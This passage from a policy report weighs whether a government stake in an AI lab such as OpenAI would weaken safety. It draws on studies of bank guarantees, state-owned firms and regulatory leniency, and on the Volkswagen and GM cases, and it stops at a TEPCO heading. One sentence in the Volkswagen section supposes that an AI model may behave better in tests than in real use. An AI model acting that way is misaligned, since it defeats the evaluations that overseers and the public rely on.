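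German banks that had never had the guarantee did not become more careful in these years. Their borrowers became riskier, probably because of a recession. The savings banks that had been riskiest, and so had gained most from the guarantee, changed the most. Investors also demanded higher interest on savings banks' bonds soon after the announcement, which suggests they took it seriously. Gropp and colleagues conclude that the guarantee had encouraged the banks to take risks.

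Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same event, finding that savings banks took more risk afterwards. They attribute this to higher borrowing costs at the Landesbanken, larger banks that belong to the German states and the savings banks. These costs spread to the savings banks and reduced the value of their future profits, so they had less to lose by failing.

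*Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) found a similar effect at the Landesbanken themselves. After July 2001, these banks lent to riskier companies than other banks, and at lower interest rates. The change was largest at the Landesbanken that expected the biggest drop in their credit ratings.

The timetable helps explain this. The Landesbanken could keep issuing guaranteed debt until July 2005, as long as it fell due by the end of 2015. They knew their future profits would shrink, but their lenders had no reason yet to watch them more closely. They borrowed heavily before the deadline. By 2006, seven of them sponsored 8.4% of the world market in asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that often financed purchases of mortgage securities.

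A guarantee therefore has two opposing effects. It makes lenders less watchful, but it also makes the company more valuable, so the owners have more to lose, provided that a failure would still wipe out their shares. The second effect matters for a lab worth $1 trillion. Since researchers disagree even about the savings banks, the German case can't show that guarantees always increase risk. But it does give a fairly strong reason not to announce years in advance that government support will end, because a lab could spend those years raising as much cheap money as possible.

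### US banks after the 2008 rescue

The closest precedent for a small federal stake in many companies is the Capital Purchase Program, through which the US Treasury invested $205 billion in 707 financial institutions in 2008 and 2009. In return, it received preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and usually carries no votes. Listed banks also gave it rights to buy their ordinary shares.

*Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) studied 521 listed banks, of which 416 had applied for the money. Regulators and the Treasury approved 329 of the applicants. The table shows how approved banks changed after the programme, compared with similar banks that were not approved.

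| Measure | Relative change at approved banks |
| --- | --- |
| Share of applications accepted for mortgages that were large relative to income | Up 4.9 percentage points |
| Average interest rate on loans, a sign of credit risk | Up 23.1% |
| Holdings of risky securities | Up 6.8% |
| Holdings of safer securities | Down 11.2% |
| Capital relative to assets | Up 13.6% |
| Estimated default risk | Up 21.4% |

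The approved banks did not lend noticeably more, but they replaced safer loans and securities with riskier ones, often within the same regulatory category. Their additional capital made them look safer by the ratios that supervisors watched most closely, while their actual risk of default increased. A lab could do something similar by passing every test its regulator requires and taking risks in areas the tests don't cover.

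Fifty-one of the approved banks never took the money. Their risk increased about as much as that of the banks that did, so the government's shares and the conditions attached to them can't have been the main cause. Repaying the Treasury also made little difference. Duchin and Sosyura think approval itself signalled which banks the government would protect again. Risk increased more at bigger banks, which fits this explanation because the government was more likely to keep protecting them.

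The Treasury might instead have approved banks that were about to become riskier anyway. To account for this, Duchin and Sosyura compared banks in similar financial condition and also predicted approvals from banks' local connections to politicians on the House finance committees. The second method works only if such connections don't affect risk in some other way, but they might, because a well-connected bank may already have expected protection.

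If this interpretation is right, a government deal with OpenAI could affect risk from the day it was announced, even if the shares carried no votes, and selling the shares later might not undo the effect. The government could send the same signal without buying anything, for example by calling a lab essential to national security, so refusing a stake would not be enough to prevent a soft budget constraint.

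### Volatile earnings and dangerous accidents

All these researchers measured risks to a company's finances. A bank that makes a risky loan may lose the money, whereas when an AI model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. In the earlier algebra, the studies concern changes in *W*, the company's worth, while AI safety policy is mainly about *H*, the harm to society.

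Profits can even become steadier as the risk of an accident rises. A chemical company that stops maintaining its safety valves saves money every year and reports steady profits until there is an explosion. A lab that postpones a profitable release for safety reasons may have a bad year followed by a very good one. By the measure in the 2011 study, the lab would look like the bigger risk-taker because its profits vary more.

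Rare disasters would barely appear in these data in any case. If each company had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a major accident each year, the expected total for 190 companies over seven years would be about 1.3 accidents. Even if state ownership halved the risk, that total would fall by less than one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Financial caution may still be connected to caution about accidents. Managers who fear public blame may avoid both bad investments and accidents, and a company that starts fewer projects has fewer chances for something to go wrong. But a company that invests less may also spend less on replacing dangerous equipment or testing its products. The finding that European companies with state owners relied heavily on their own cash suggests that safety spending could suffer in a bad year. These studies therefore give only weak evidence about whether state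 ownership makes accidents more or less likely.

### Which companies a lab would resemble

The results for financial firms are more directly useful for judging whether a lab would expect a rescue, because in this respect a frontier lab is more like a large bank than a privatised water company. It can quickly shift money into risky projects, it depends on outside financing, and a government might consider it too important to fail. It also has little of the steady demand that makes a water company's earnings predictable.

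The comparison with banks is imperfect because banks fund themselves mostly with debt, and a guarantee mainly protects lenders. Labs have raised much of their money by selling shares, and a rescue may leave shareholders with nothing. The expectation of a rescue would therefore affect a lab mainly through its lenders, chip suppliers and data-centre builders, who might give it more generous terms. The effect could become large, because labs have promised to buy so much computing power.

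A passive 5% stake would probably resemble the American bank programme more than the state's stakes in privatised companies. It would signal government support, but the state would not appoint managers, and cautious state-appointed managers may be why the privatised companies had steadier earnings. If other labs also gave the state 5%, all of them might conclude that the government would not let the industry collapse.

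With half the votes, the state would be closer to the position it held in many of the privatised companies. Its directors could resist a hurried expansion, especially one that threatened jobs. The lab might then invest more slowly in ordinary years but expect more help in a crisis, because the public owns so much of it. Slower investment would reduce some of the pressure to race but would not ensure that anyone tested the models properly.

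### What part-state-owned companies publish

The evidence on disclosure is somewhat more favourable to state ownership. Eng and Mak (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Voluntary Disclosure*, scored companies in Singapore on the strategic, financial and other information they disclosed voluntarily. Companies with significant government ownership disclosed more, as did companies whose managers owned fewer shares. Having another kind of large shareholder made no clear difference.

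*Corporate Governance and Valuation of GLCs in Singapore*, a study of government-linked companies, attributes its favourable results to a unique governance structure that combines government involvement with good corporate governance and greater transparency. The same government stake might bring less transparency in a country whose officials have more to hide or face less pressure to run companies well.

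There is broader evidence on environmental conduct, which is closer to AI safety because pollution mostly harms people outside the company. In *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*, Hsu, Liang and Matos (2021) studied listed companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017. State-owned companies got better environmental ratings and emitted less carbon dioxide in total. The emissions result is more convincing, because the ratings depend partly on what companies report about themselves.

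Hsu and co-authors also found that state-owned companies improved their environmental ratings after the Fukushima nuclear disaster in March 2011, especially utilities and companies in countries with more nuclear power. State owners may therefore respond to a danger once an accident elsewhere has made it obvious. Such a response would help after a first serious AI accident, but the finding is little evidence that state owners would act on a warning from a laboratory test.

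Selection is a smaller worry here than in the studies of financial risk. Hsu and co-authors found that formerly state-owned companies still had better ratings than others, whereas their ratings should have been worse if governments had kept clean companies and sold dirty ones. State-owned companies also improved when a government moved to the left, which suggests that the owner's wishes matter. But a new government can change its regulations as well as its instructions to companies, so this test does not completely isolate the effect of ownership.

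Managers' personal preferences may explain some of the effect. Environmental engagement was greater at companies whose chief executive was close to retirement or had held the job for a long time. But state ownership still predicted better environmental conduct after the researchers accounted for this.

Hsu and colleagues found that state ownership had a larger effect in countries with weak environmental regulation, so ownership may partly substitute for missing rules. This gives some support to state ownership of shares in AI developers, which face few binding safety laws. However, the effect came from direct holdings by domestic governments. They found no effect for holdings by sovereign wealth funds, which they describe as more concerned with financial returns. OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund looks more like one of these funds than a direct government holding. The Sanders fund would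 have the same name but a public mandate and half the votes, so it's harder to classify.

They also found no similar improvement in the quality of corporate governance, such as how well a board supervises managers. A state-owned company can evidently pursue a public goal that its government cares about and still have ordinary internal oversight. At a partly state-owned lab, bad news from a testing team might therefore still not reach the directors.

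Results from China are more mixed. Liang and Langbein (2021) found that provinces with a more dominant state sector emitted less sulphur dioxide, but the effect was significant only where there were few corruption investigations. Few investigations could mean that officials are honest or that nobody is checking, so it is hard to draw a lesson about oversight. Unlike the research on earnings, the study measures a harm to outsiders.

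### Informing the state and informing the public

A company can privately inform a government shareholder without informing anyone else. Eng and Mak counted only what companies published, and ratings of environmental conduct don't cover what managers tell ministers in private. A government stake in a lab could increase disclosure to the state while reducing disclosure to the public.

Firms would probably disclose more to the state in private if it had directors on their boards, partly because managers might speak more freely to a part-owner than to a regulator who could use the information to punish them. A passive state shareholder would learn little this way because it would have no director to ask questions.

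Once the state knows about a danger, it may have reasons to keep quiet. Publishing a failed test could lower the value of the state's shares, help foreign rivals or embarrass the officials who approved the investment. The lab could answer its critics by pointing out that the government already knew. Governments can keep such secrets without owning shares, but a stake adds a financial reason to do so.

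Evidence from China supports the worry that its state-owned companies answer mainly to the government. Kao, Fung and Li studied why companies do social responsibility work and concluded that at state-owned firms this work seemed to serve the government's interest more than that of other affected groups. Managers also appeared to overspend on it for political reasons or to improve their own reputations. An American lab in which the government held a 5% stake would be in a very different position, but it too might learn which safety work pleased officials and do less of the rest.

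How much a company publishes is also a poor guide to whether it discloses serious problems. Volkswagen and General Motors both published long annual reports but concealed such problems while governments owned some of their shares. For an AI lab, the useful measure would be how soon people outside both the company and the government learned about a specific danger.

A law could keep private disclosure from replacing public disclosure by requiring a lab to publish, after a fixed delay, any safety finding it gives to a government director, except details that would help an attacker. This rule would work best if someone other than the officials who manage the shares decided which details were exempt.

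## How governments enforce rules against organisations they own

A government that owns part of a lab loses money when its own regulator takes one of the lab's products off the market. The central objection to public stakes is that this could make the regulator hesitate to stop a dangerous model. *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, Cato Institute, 2026) points out that the conflict of interest can start before the government owns anything. Federal contracts, antitrust cases and permits all affect a lab's costs, so a lab that "volunteers" its shares is not bargaining on ordinary market terms.

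The size of the conflict can partly be calculated. Researchers have studied whether it changes how regulators treat power plants, water utilities and Chinese listed companies.

### What a delay would cost the Treasury

If a regulator delayed a model and OpenAI lost a tenth of its $852 billion valuation, a government with the proposed 5% stake would lose $4.26 billion on paper. But the government already has a larger financial reason for leniency, because the 21% federal corporate tax gives the Treasury 21 cents of each extra dollar of taxable profit. The stake would add about 4 cents, which is 5% of the 79 cents left for shareholders.

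| State's holding | State's share of an extra dollar of profit | Loss on shares if the lab's value falls by 10% | Loss of future tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 cents | None | $22.6 billion |
| 5% | 25 cents | $4.26 billion | $22.6 billion |
| 50% | 60.5 cents | $42.6 billion | $22.6 billion |

The last column assumes that the lab's value consists entirely of future profits and that the lab pays the full tax rate on them. A lab with large past losses will pay less tax for years. But even at an effective rate of 10%, the same fall in value would cost the Treasury about $9.5 billion in tax, more than twice the loss on a 5% stake.

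Money alone doesn't decide how strictly governments regulate. American drug regulators regularly reject medicines whose profits the Treasury would have taxed. Compared with the interest the state already has through taxes, a 5% stake in a lab increases its financial interest by less than a fifth, while a 50% stake nearly triples it.

The comparison with tax understates the conflict if the government owns shares in only one lab, such as OpenAI, because tax gives it an interest in the whole industry. When customers leave that lab for an American rival, much of the tax revenue moves with them. If rivals picked up 80% of the lost profit and paid the same rate, the Treasury's tax loss would shrink from $22.6 billion to $4.5 billion, about the same as its loss on a 5% stake.

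A fall in a company's share price is also much easier to see than lost tax revenue. A listed company's shares can fall within minutes of an announcement, and any journalist can work out the government's loss from the size of its holding. Lost tax revenue is spread over many years, and no official has to explain why one company paid less than expected.

Some evidence from China suggests that state owners respond to share prices. Before a 2005 reform, the state generally could not trade its shares in listed companies on the stock exchange. According to *CEO accountability for corporate fraud*, the reform gave the controlling shareholders of state-owned companies a reason to hold chief executives more accountable for misconduct that reduced the company's value. This is encouraging where misconduct lowers the share price, but an owner who watches the price might also blame a chief executive for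 a costly safety delay.

The staff of a safety agency would not own any of the government's shares, so the conflict of interest would affect them only if someone who cared about the shares, such as a cabinet secretary or the president, could overrule or dismiss them. How often that happens can't be calculated, so the enforcement records matter more.

### Public power plants, hospitals and water utilities

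The best-known comparison is *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016), which covers two American laws that apply equally to public and private organisations. Konisky and Teodoro examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for differences such as size, state, earlier violations and local poverty.

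| Outcome | Public compared with private facilities | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant or hospital out of compliance with the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Plant or hospital listed as a high-priority violator | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water utility's health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utility's monitoring and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for a plant or hospital that broke the rules | 1% less likely | No |
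| A fine for a plant or hospital that broke the rules | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against a water utility that broke the rules | 3% less likely | No |

These are relative differences, and some are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a typical year, so a 9% higher rate means about one extra facility in a hundred. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant. The evidence for lenient punishment is mainly the result on fines. Konisky and Teodoro also count the result for water utilities because their data cover nearly every large utility, but differences can arise by chance even in complete data.

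Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by managers' incentives. A public manager who needs new pollution controls has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or charges, while a private manager can usually pass the cost on to customers. Public managers also have less to fear from a regulator. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can threaten to put a private company out of business, but it can hardly threaten to close the US Navy. If it fines a city hospital, it takes money from the public it is supposed to protect.

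Public bodies can also appeal to political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of administrative and court disputes over its Tellico Dam, then won an exemption through legislation. Regulators who expect to lose such disputes have less reason to start them. Konisky and Teodoro quote a 1977 essay by Wilson and Rachal, who concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

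Much of this explanation does not apply to a listed company with a state shareholder. A lab can raise money from customers and investors without a legislature's approval, and other labs could replace it if a regulator shut it down. Fines would also still work. A $1 billion fine on a wholly federal lab would only move money between the government's own accounts. If the government owned 5% of the lab, it would collect $1 billion and lose about $50 million on its shares, and private shareholders would lose the other $950 million. At 50%, private shareholders would still lose $500 million.

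Only the political appeal applies here. A lab partly owned by the federal government can ask it to intervene with the regulator, and officials might find it awkward to refuse.

Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants in the study, while the EPA and state agencies enforced the law, so the regulators mostly had no financial interest in the plants. Their leniency probably came from politics or sympathy rather than money. A federal stake in an AI lab would add a financial motive to these, and the study doesn't measure how much that would matter.

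### Facilities that respond better to punishment

Earnhart and Jacobson reached a more favourable conclusion about public bodies under a third law, the Clean Water Act. They studied 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states from 1997 to 2016, according to *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, a summary from IPSR, a research institute at the University of Kansas. Government-owned facilities committed fewer violations after a regulator punished them, while punishing private facilities had no statistically significant effect.

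This conflicts with the idea that penalties barely affect public managers. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that these managers may respond because of institutional motives other than money, which seems plausible if their careers depend on elected officials. But the result concerns how facilities behave after a penalty. Private facilities may already have been more careful because they feared one, in which case punishing them would change little.

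Enforcement also varied by type of facility. Municipal sewage plants exceeded pollution limits more often than private facilities, and regulators took action against them more often. Other government-owned facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, had fewer such violations than private ones, and regulators paid them less attention. This may have been a sensible response to their better record rather than leniency.

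The two studies also found different results on disclosure. Public water utilities failed to test their water or report the results properly more often than private ones, but municipal sewage plants reported much more diligently than private facilities. Public ownership evidently has no consistent effect on honesty towards a regulator, even within one country and under one agency.

### Fraud at Chinese listed companies

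Many Chinese companies resemble a partly state-owned lab more closely in that they have both state and private shareholders and trade on a stock exchange. *Player and Referee Roles Held Jointly* (Hou and Moore, 2010) examined how often the securities regulator acted against such companies for fraud. A larger state share was associated with fewer enforcement actions among state-owned enterprises, which Hou and Moore attribute to political ties between the companies and the regulator. A larger state share was associated with more enforcement among privatised companies in which the state had kept some shares.

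Counts of enforcement actions are hard to interpret because they depend on both how often companies break the rules and how often regulators catch them. Suppose 10% of private companies commit fraud and the regulator catches half of them, while 20% of state-owned companies commit fraud and it catches a fifth of those. The regulator would then act against 5% of private companies and 4% of state-owned ones, so the state-owned companies would look more honest even though they committed fraud twice as often.

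*Does the form of state ownership and political connections influence the incidence*, a study of Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2018, tried to estimate separately the chance that a company commits fraud and the chance that the regulator detects it, using a statistical model. State ownership appeared to make fraud more likely and detection less likely. Companies under local governments were more likely to commit fraud and escape punishment than those under the central government.

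One would expect this pattern if state ownership led to capture, and it comes from companies with private shareholders. However, nobody can observe undetected fraud, so the estimates depend on the model's assumptions. The Chinese regulator is also less independent of the government than American agencies usually are. The results are a reason to take the objection seriously, but they can't be used to predict how often an American regulator would overlook a violation at a lab.

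### Connected executives and deaths at work

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) studied workplace deaths at Chinese mining, metals, chemicals, oil and construction companies. Its data cover 276 listed companies and 1,332 deaths from 2008 to 2013. The paper counted a company as politically connected if one of its top executives had previously been a vice-mayor or more senior official.

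Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the others. After adjusting for size, industry, province and other differences, Fisman and Wang estimate that the death rate was two to three times as high at connected companies. The same company also had a higher death rate when it had connected executives than when it didn't, so the gap can't simply reflect some businesses always being more dangerous than others.

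Among companies in the study that gained or lost a connection, the press reported major safety violations in 4.6% of death-free years without a connection and in none of those with one. In years with deaths, the rate was about 16% with or without a connection. The numbers are small, and the difference in death-free years could be due to chance, but the results suggest that connections protected companies from inspections until workers died.

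Such leniency would be especially harmful in AI, where a regulator may need to stop a model before the first serious accident. It also eventually costs shareholders money. In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, shares of connected companies fell about 8% more than those of unconnected ones. A far-sighted state shareholder would therefore have a financial reason to want strict inspections, though it would have to give up the higher profits that connected companies earned until an accident happened.

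Fisman and Wang measured personal connections, not state shareholdings. They controlled for the state's share and found that it had no consistent link to deaths, and the result for connections hardly changed. Companies might also hire former officials because they expect accidents. Fisman and Wang doubt this, because investors would then have been less surprised by accidents at connected companies, and those companies' shares should have fallen less.

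A passive stake might therefore do little harm of this kind, but one that brought former officials into a lab's management could do more. State ownership and such connections often went together in China, where the state owned an average of 30% of connected companies and 17% of the others. A lab can also hire former officials without selling the government any shares, so refusing state ownership would not prevent the problem.

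### Nuclear plants sold to profit-seeking owners

Even if public ownership weakens enforcement, profit-seeking owners might still be worse for safety. The American nuclear industry offers a partial test. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those that were not for sale, which removes the effect of industry-wide trends.

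Safety did not get worse and may have improved. Fires, unplanned power changes, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the sold reactors, although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors also generated more electricity, so any improvement did not come from running them less.

Hausman thinks the new owners had more to lose from a shutdown. A price-regulated utility could largely recover its costs from customers, but a company that sold power on the market lost profit every day a reactor was idle. For example, a hypothetical 1,000-megawatt reactor that makes $30 on each megawatt-hour would earn $720,000 a day, so a safety problem that closed it for a month would cost its owner about $22 million, plus repairs.

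This explanation depends on a regulator willing to close unsafe plants. Hausman stresses that limited liability makes strict regulation necessary in any case. She also warns that owners of a plant close to retirement may skip repairs because they have few future profits left to protect. A lab that expected a rival to overtake it soon might behave the same way.

The improvement itself is in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. The safer conclusion is that measured safety did not clearly deteriorate, and the measures are weak evidence about the risk of a meltdown.

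The sales also tested the effect of exposure to market profits, not state ownership, since most of the sellers were private companies too. They matter for AI mainly because they show how the pursuit of profit can encourage safety. A lab that would lose its revenue if a regulator withdrew an unsafe model has a strong reason to test the model properly. If a government stake made the regulator less willing to withdraw models, this incentive would weaken even if the lab still tried to maximise profit.

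### Keeping the owner away from the regulator

Governments usually address this by giving ownership and regulation to different bodies, as Norway does with its oil industry. The United States did something similar for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted reactors and regulated their safety. A 1974 law gave the development of nuclear power to one agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*).

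Rothwell attributes the slowdown in licensing of new plants in the late 1970s to the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant and the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The slowdown therefore doesn't prove that the separation worked, since an agency that still combined both roles might also have become stricter.

China's experience is less encouraging. Until 2001, the ministries responsible for increasing coal and industrial production also supervised safety. The government then created a separate safety regulator and later made it a full ministry. Enforcement remained weak, according to Fisman and Wang, because it relied on local safety boards, which may have lacked independence from local officials. Those officials had reason to want more coal, because their careers depended largely on economic growth.

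Changing those career incentives seems to have had more effect. From 2005, some provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which made officials' promotion depend on keeping deaths below a target. In provinces that introduced the rules during the study, the death rate fell by 86% at connected companies and by 30% at others. Deaths were falling throughout China, so the rules can't account for the whole decline, but the national trend doesn't explain why connected companies improved so much more.

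Pollution fines fell at connected companies after the rules took effect, and Fisman and Wang suspect that these companies began using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead. Provinces also chose whether to adopt the rules, and a target for deaths gives officials a reason to hide deaths.

Giving regulators stronger legal powers may also help. Hou and Moore found that a March 2001 regulation, which strengthened the Chinese securities regulator's powers to inspect listed companies, reduced the apparent leniency towards state-owned enterprises. Konisky and Teodoro suggest enforcing rules more aggressively against public bodies, subsidising their compliance, or privatising them, but they did not test any of these.

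Many governments already use the simplest safeguard, applying the same law to state-owned companies as to others. *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that state-owned companies usually face much the same regulations and taxes as other companies but often enjoy special advantages in practice. A clause holding a partly public lab to the same safety rules as its rivals would therefore be worth having but would do little by itself to ensure equal treatment.

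None of these studies isolates the effect of separating a government's shareholding from its regulator on the enforcement of safety rules at the same companies. The case for separation rests on the plausible idea that officials find it easier to be strict when nobody in their own agency is responsible for the share price. In the United States, both agencies might still answer to the same president. The Sanders bill protects the commissioners who hold the shares from arbitrary dismissal, but it would not stop the president from dismissing the head of a safety agency for delaying a model.

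The promotion rules have the best evidence behind them, but they would be hard to copy for AI. Chinese officials could count deaths every year, whereas an AI regulator whose career depended on avoiding catastrophes would look successful in almost any year, whether or not the agency had done its work. A government could instead reward the agency for finding dangerous flaws before release. This would work only if someone other than the agency and the lab judged how dangerous the flaws were.

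## Safety failures at four part-state-owned companies

Volkswagen, General Motors, the Japanese utility TEPCO and the Norwegian oil company Equinor each had a large state shareholder when a serious failure came to light, or had lost one weeks before. The four failures are well documented and show how state owners and regulators behaved at these companies.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

The German state of Lower Saxony held 20.0% of Volkswagen's votes at the end of 2015, according to Volkswagen's *Shareholder structure*. The Porsche holding company had 52.2% and Qatar 17.0%. Many Volkswagen shares carry no votes, so Lower Saxony's holding was about 12% of the company's capital.

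Lower Saxony appoints two of the 20 members of Volkswagen's supervisory board, which oversees the managers. Major shareholder decisions need more than four-fifths of the votes, so the state can block them alone. It has mostly used these powers to protect German factories and prevent a takeover.

On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Volkswagen's management report for that year describes the EPA's allegation that undisclosed software in some four-cylinder diesel engines, from model years 2009 to 2015, had evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides when a car was on a test stand. University researchers had already found that the cars polluted far more on the road. According to Porsche SE's accounts, authorities in other countries opened inquiries only after the EPA and its Californian counterpart had gone public.

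There is no public evidence that Lower Saxony's directors knew about the software. In 2015 they were the state's premier and its economics minister, who had little chance of finding a hidden function in engine code. Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi reported that even its own managers declared they had known nothing about similar problems in a larger engine until the EPA told them. The managers had a motive to deny knowledge, but their statement may have been true.

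State ownership does not clearly explain why German regulators missed Volkswagen's deception. A German state owned shares in the company, but the federal motor authority approves cars, and the federal government owned no shares. American limits on nitrogen oxides were also stricter, so Volkswagen had more to hide in the United States. Still, the EPA did not have to worry about German jobs or dividends when it accused the company.

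The chief executive resigned within days, and Volkswagen (2015) set aside €6.5 billion for repairs and winning back customers. Lower Saxony's share of that initial sum was about €770 million before tax. The supervisory board, including Lower Saxony's two directors, then oversaw the law firm that investigated the deception. Lower Saxony kept its shares and its special rights.

A lab's safety tests could fail in a similar way, because an AI model may behave better in tests than when customers use it. A state director who reads summaries of test results would be unlikely to notice the difference.

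### General Motors' ignition switches

The US Treasury created a new General Motors (GM) out of the bankrupt one in July 2009. The Treasury's stake peaked at 60.8%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sells rest of GM stock* (2013). The Treasury began selling in 2010, held 2.2% by November 2013 and sold its last shares on 9 December. It recovered $39 billion of the $49.5 billion it had spent, according to The Columbian's *Government sells remaining stake in GM, loses $10.5B on bailout* (2013). The Obama administration had promised to stay out of daily management and vote only on major matters, such as the choice of directors.

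Less than eight weeks after the government sold its last GM shares, the company decided to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. A driver's knee could bump the key and turn the switch out of its "run" position, which shut off the engine, the power steering and the airbags. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had accepted 114 claims for deaths. The timing raises the suspicion that the government hid the defect until it had sold its shares.

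The history of the defect makes this unlikely. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015) comes with a statement of facts that GM admitted. In 2002 an engineer approved the part, which he called "the switch from hell", although it had failed to meet GM's specifications. In 2004 and 2005, engineers rejected several repairs, including a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. A manager kept the word "stall" out of a 2005 bulletin to dealers to avoid the regulator's attention.

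In 2006 the engineer authorised a stronger switch for new cars but left the part number unchanged, so nobody could tell the old switch from the new one without taking them apart. An engineer working for a dead driver's family eventually did this and found the difference. GM made all these decisions before the Treasury owned any shares.

However, the federal government was a GM shareholder for all but about two months of the criminal concealment, and its ownership did not end it. By the spring of 2012, some GM employees knew that the switch could disable the airbags. They kept the matter outside the normal recall process because they wanted answers to every likely question before they told the regulator. In October 2012 and November 2013, GM staff also gave the regulator misleading presentations about the company's recall process.

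Treasury officials probably didn't know about the defect. An inquiry that GM commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas concluded that the chief executive, Mary Barra, learned of it only after the recall decision, and the Treasury is unlikely to have heard before she did. But Valukas was hardly independent, since he was chairman of GM's outside law firm (Insurance Journal, 2014) and later represented the company in its settlement with prosecutors. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called his report "a corporate defense against criminal charges". He found no deliberate cover-up, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), but a year later prosecutors charged GM with a scheme to conceal the defect, and the company admitted the facts behind the charge.

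### Why the car regulator missed the defect

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had been receiving data on the switch since 2003. In November 2007, 20 months before the Treasury's investment, it decided not to investigate why airbags were failing in these cars. Its staff wrongly assumed that the airbags had not deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road.

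The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle* (2015) reports that NHTSA struggled to process the complaints and documents it received. One employee, who spent half his day on other work, screened about 330 complaints a day and set aside roughly 90% of them. Three people who analysed airbag failures had no training in airbags. From 2012, GM sent most of its documents in a newer Word format that the agency's software couldn't process, and nobody at NHTSA noticed until after the recall.

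According to the audit, in the last months before the recall the screener forwarded only 3% of complaints about the affected GM cars for further review, compared with about 10% of all complaints. This difference could support a charge of favouritism, but he would probably have set aside the same complaints about a Ford, because he gave low priority to engine trouble and a slipping ignition switch looks like engine trouble to the driver.

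NHTSA was also slow to act against companies in which the government had no stake. The audit describes a carmaker, evidently Honda, that had failed to report about 1,700 claims of death or injury. NHTSA's staff asked about inconsistencies in the carmaker's data around the end of 2011, then took no action until the company confessed in October 2014. A maker of recreational vehicles went nearly ten years without filing required reports, although the agency had known since 2004.

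Federal ownership is therefore a poor explanation for NHTSA's failure. It may still have had a small effect, because the agency passed up further chances to investigate in 2010, while the Treasury held a majority stake. The auditors found ordinary reasons for those decisions too. One employee who reviewed a crash report in 2010 didn't pass on the results because screening for defects wasn't his job.

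The rescue itself may have mattered more than the government's shares. The 2009 bankruptcy sale gave the new GM some protection from liability for the old company's conduct, though courts later limited it. A government that rescued a failing AI lab on similar terms would reduce the harm that the lab itself has to pay for, which is *L* in the earlier algebra.

GM forfeited $900 million, dismissed 15 employees and set up a board committee on risk. Prosecutors had to rely on laws against concealment and fraud, because Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a safety defect.

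### The Volt fire

A fire in an electric car is a more direct test of the conflict of interest, because this time NHTSA knew about the problem while the Treasury owned about a quarter of GM. In May 2011 the agency crash-tested a Chevrolet Volt. Three weeks later, the wrecked car and the vehicles parked around it caught fire in storage. NHTSA learned of this on 6 June but did not tell the public until Bloomberg reported it in November.

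House Republicans blamed an "unnatural relationship" between the administration and the carmakers it had rescued, according to Bloomberg News. NHTSA's head, David Strickland, swore at a hearing in January 2012 that none of his superiors had asked him to withhold anything (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Volt Vehicle Fire*, 2012). Before opening a formal investigation, his staff had tried to find out whether the Volt had caused the fire. They crashed more Volts, none of which burned, and then deliberately damaged three battery packs. One caught fire on 24 November, and the agency opened the investigation the next day.

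Strickland's explanation is plausible. About 6,000 Volts were on the road, and none had burned after a crash. NHTSA usually keeps its preliminary work confidential, and few preliminary inquiries involve this much testing. The committee's critics had better grounds for complaint about two other events. Strickland did not mention the fire when he testified to the same subcommittee in October, though members asked about the safety of new vehicle technology. The transportation secretary then declared the car safe on 6 December, while the investigation was still open.

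Even if someone had held the news back for political reasons, the motive might not have been the state's shares. President Obama wanted a million electric cars on the road by 2015, and his administration was negotiating new fuel-economy rules that summer.

The government's shares in GM did damage NHTSA's credibility. The agency closed the case on 20 January after finding no pattern of defects, and GM offered to reinforce the battery housing. "We pulled no punches," Strickland told the hearing, according to the Associated Press' *NHTSA*. The committee's chairman, Darrell Issa, replied that he didn't believe him. If the government owned part of OpenAI, an agency that cleared an OpenAI model might face the same disbelief even when it was right.

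### TEPCO's broken detectors

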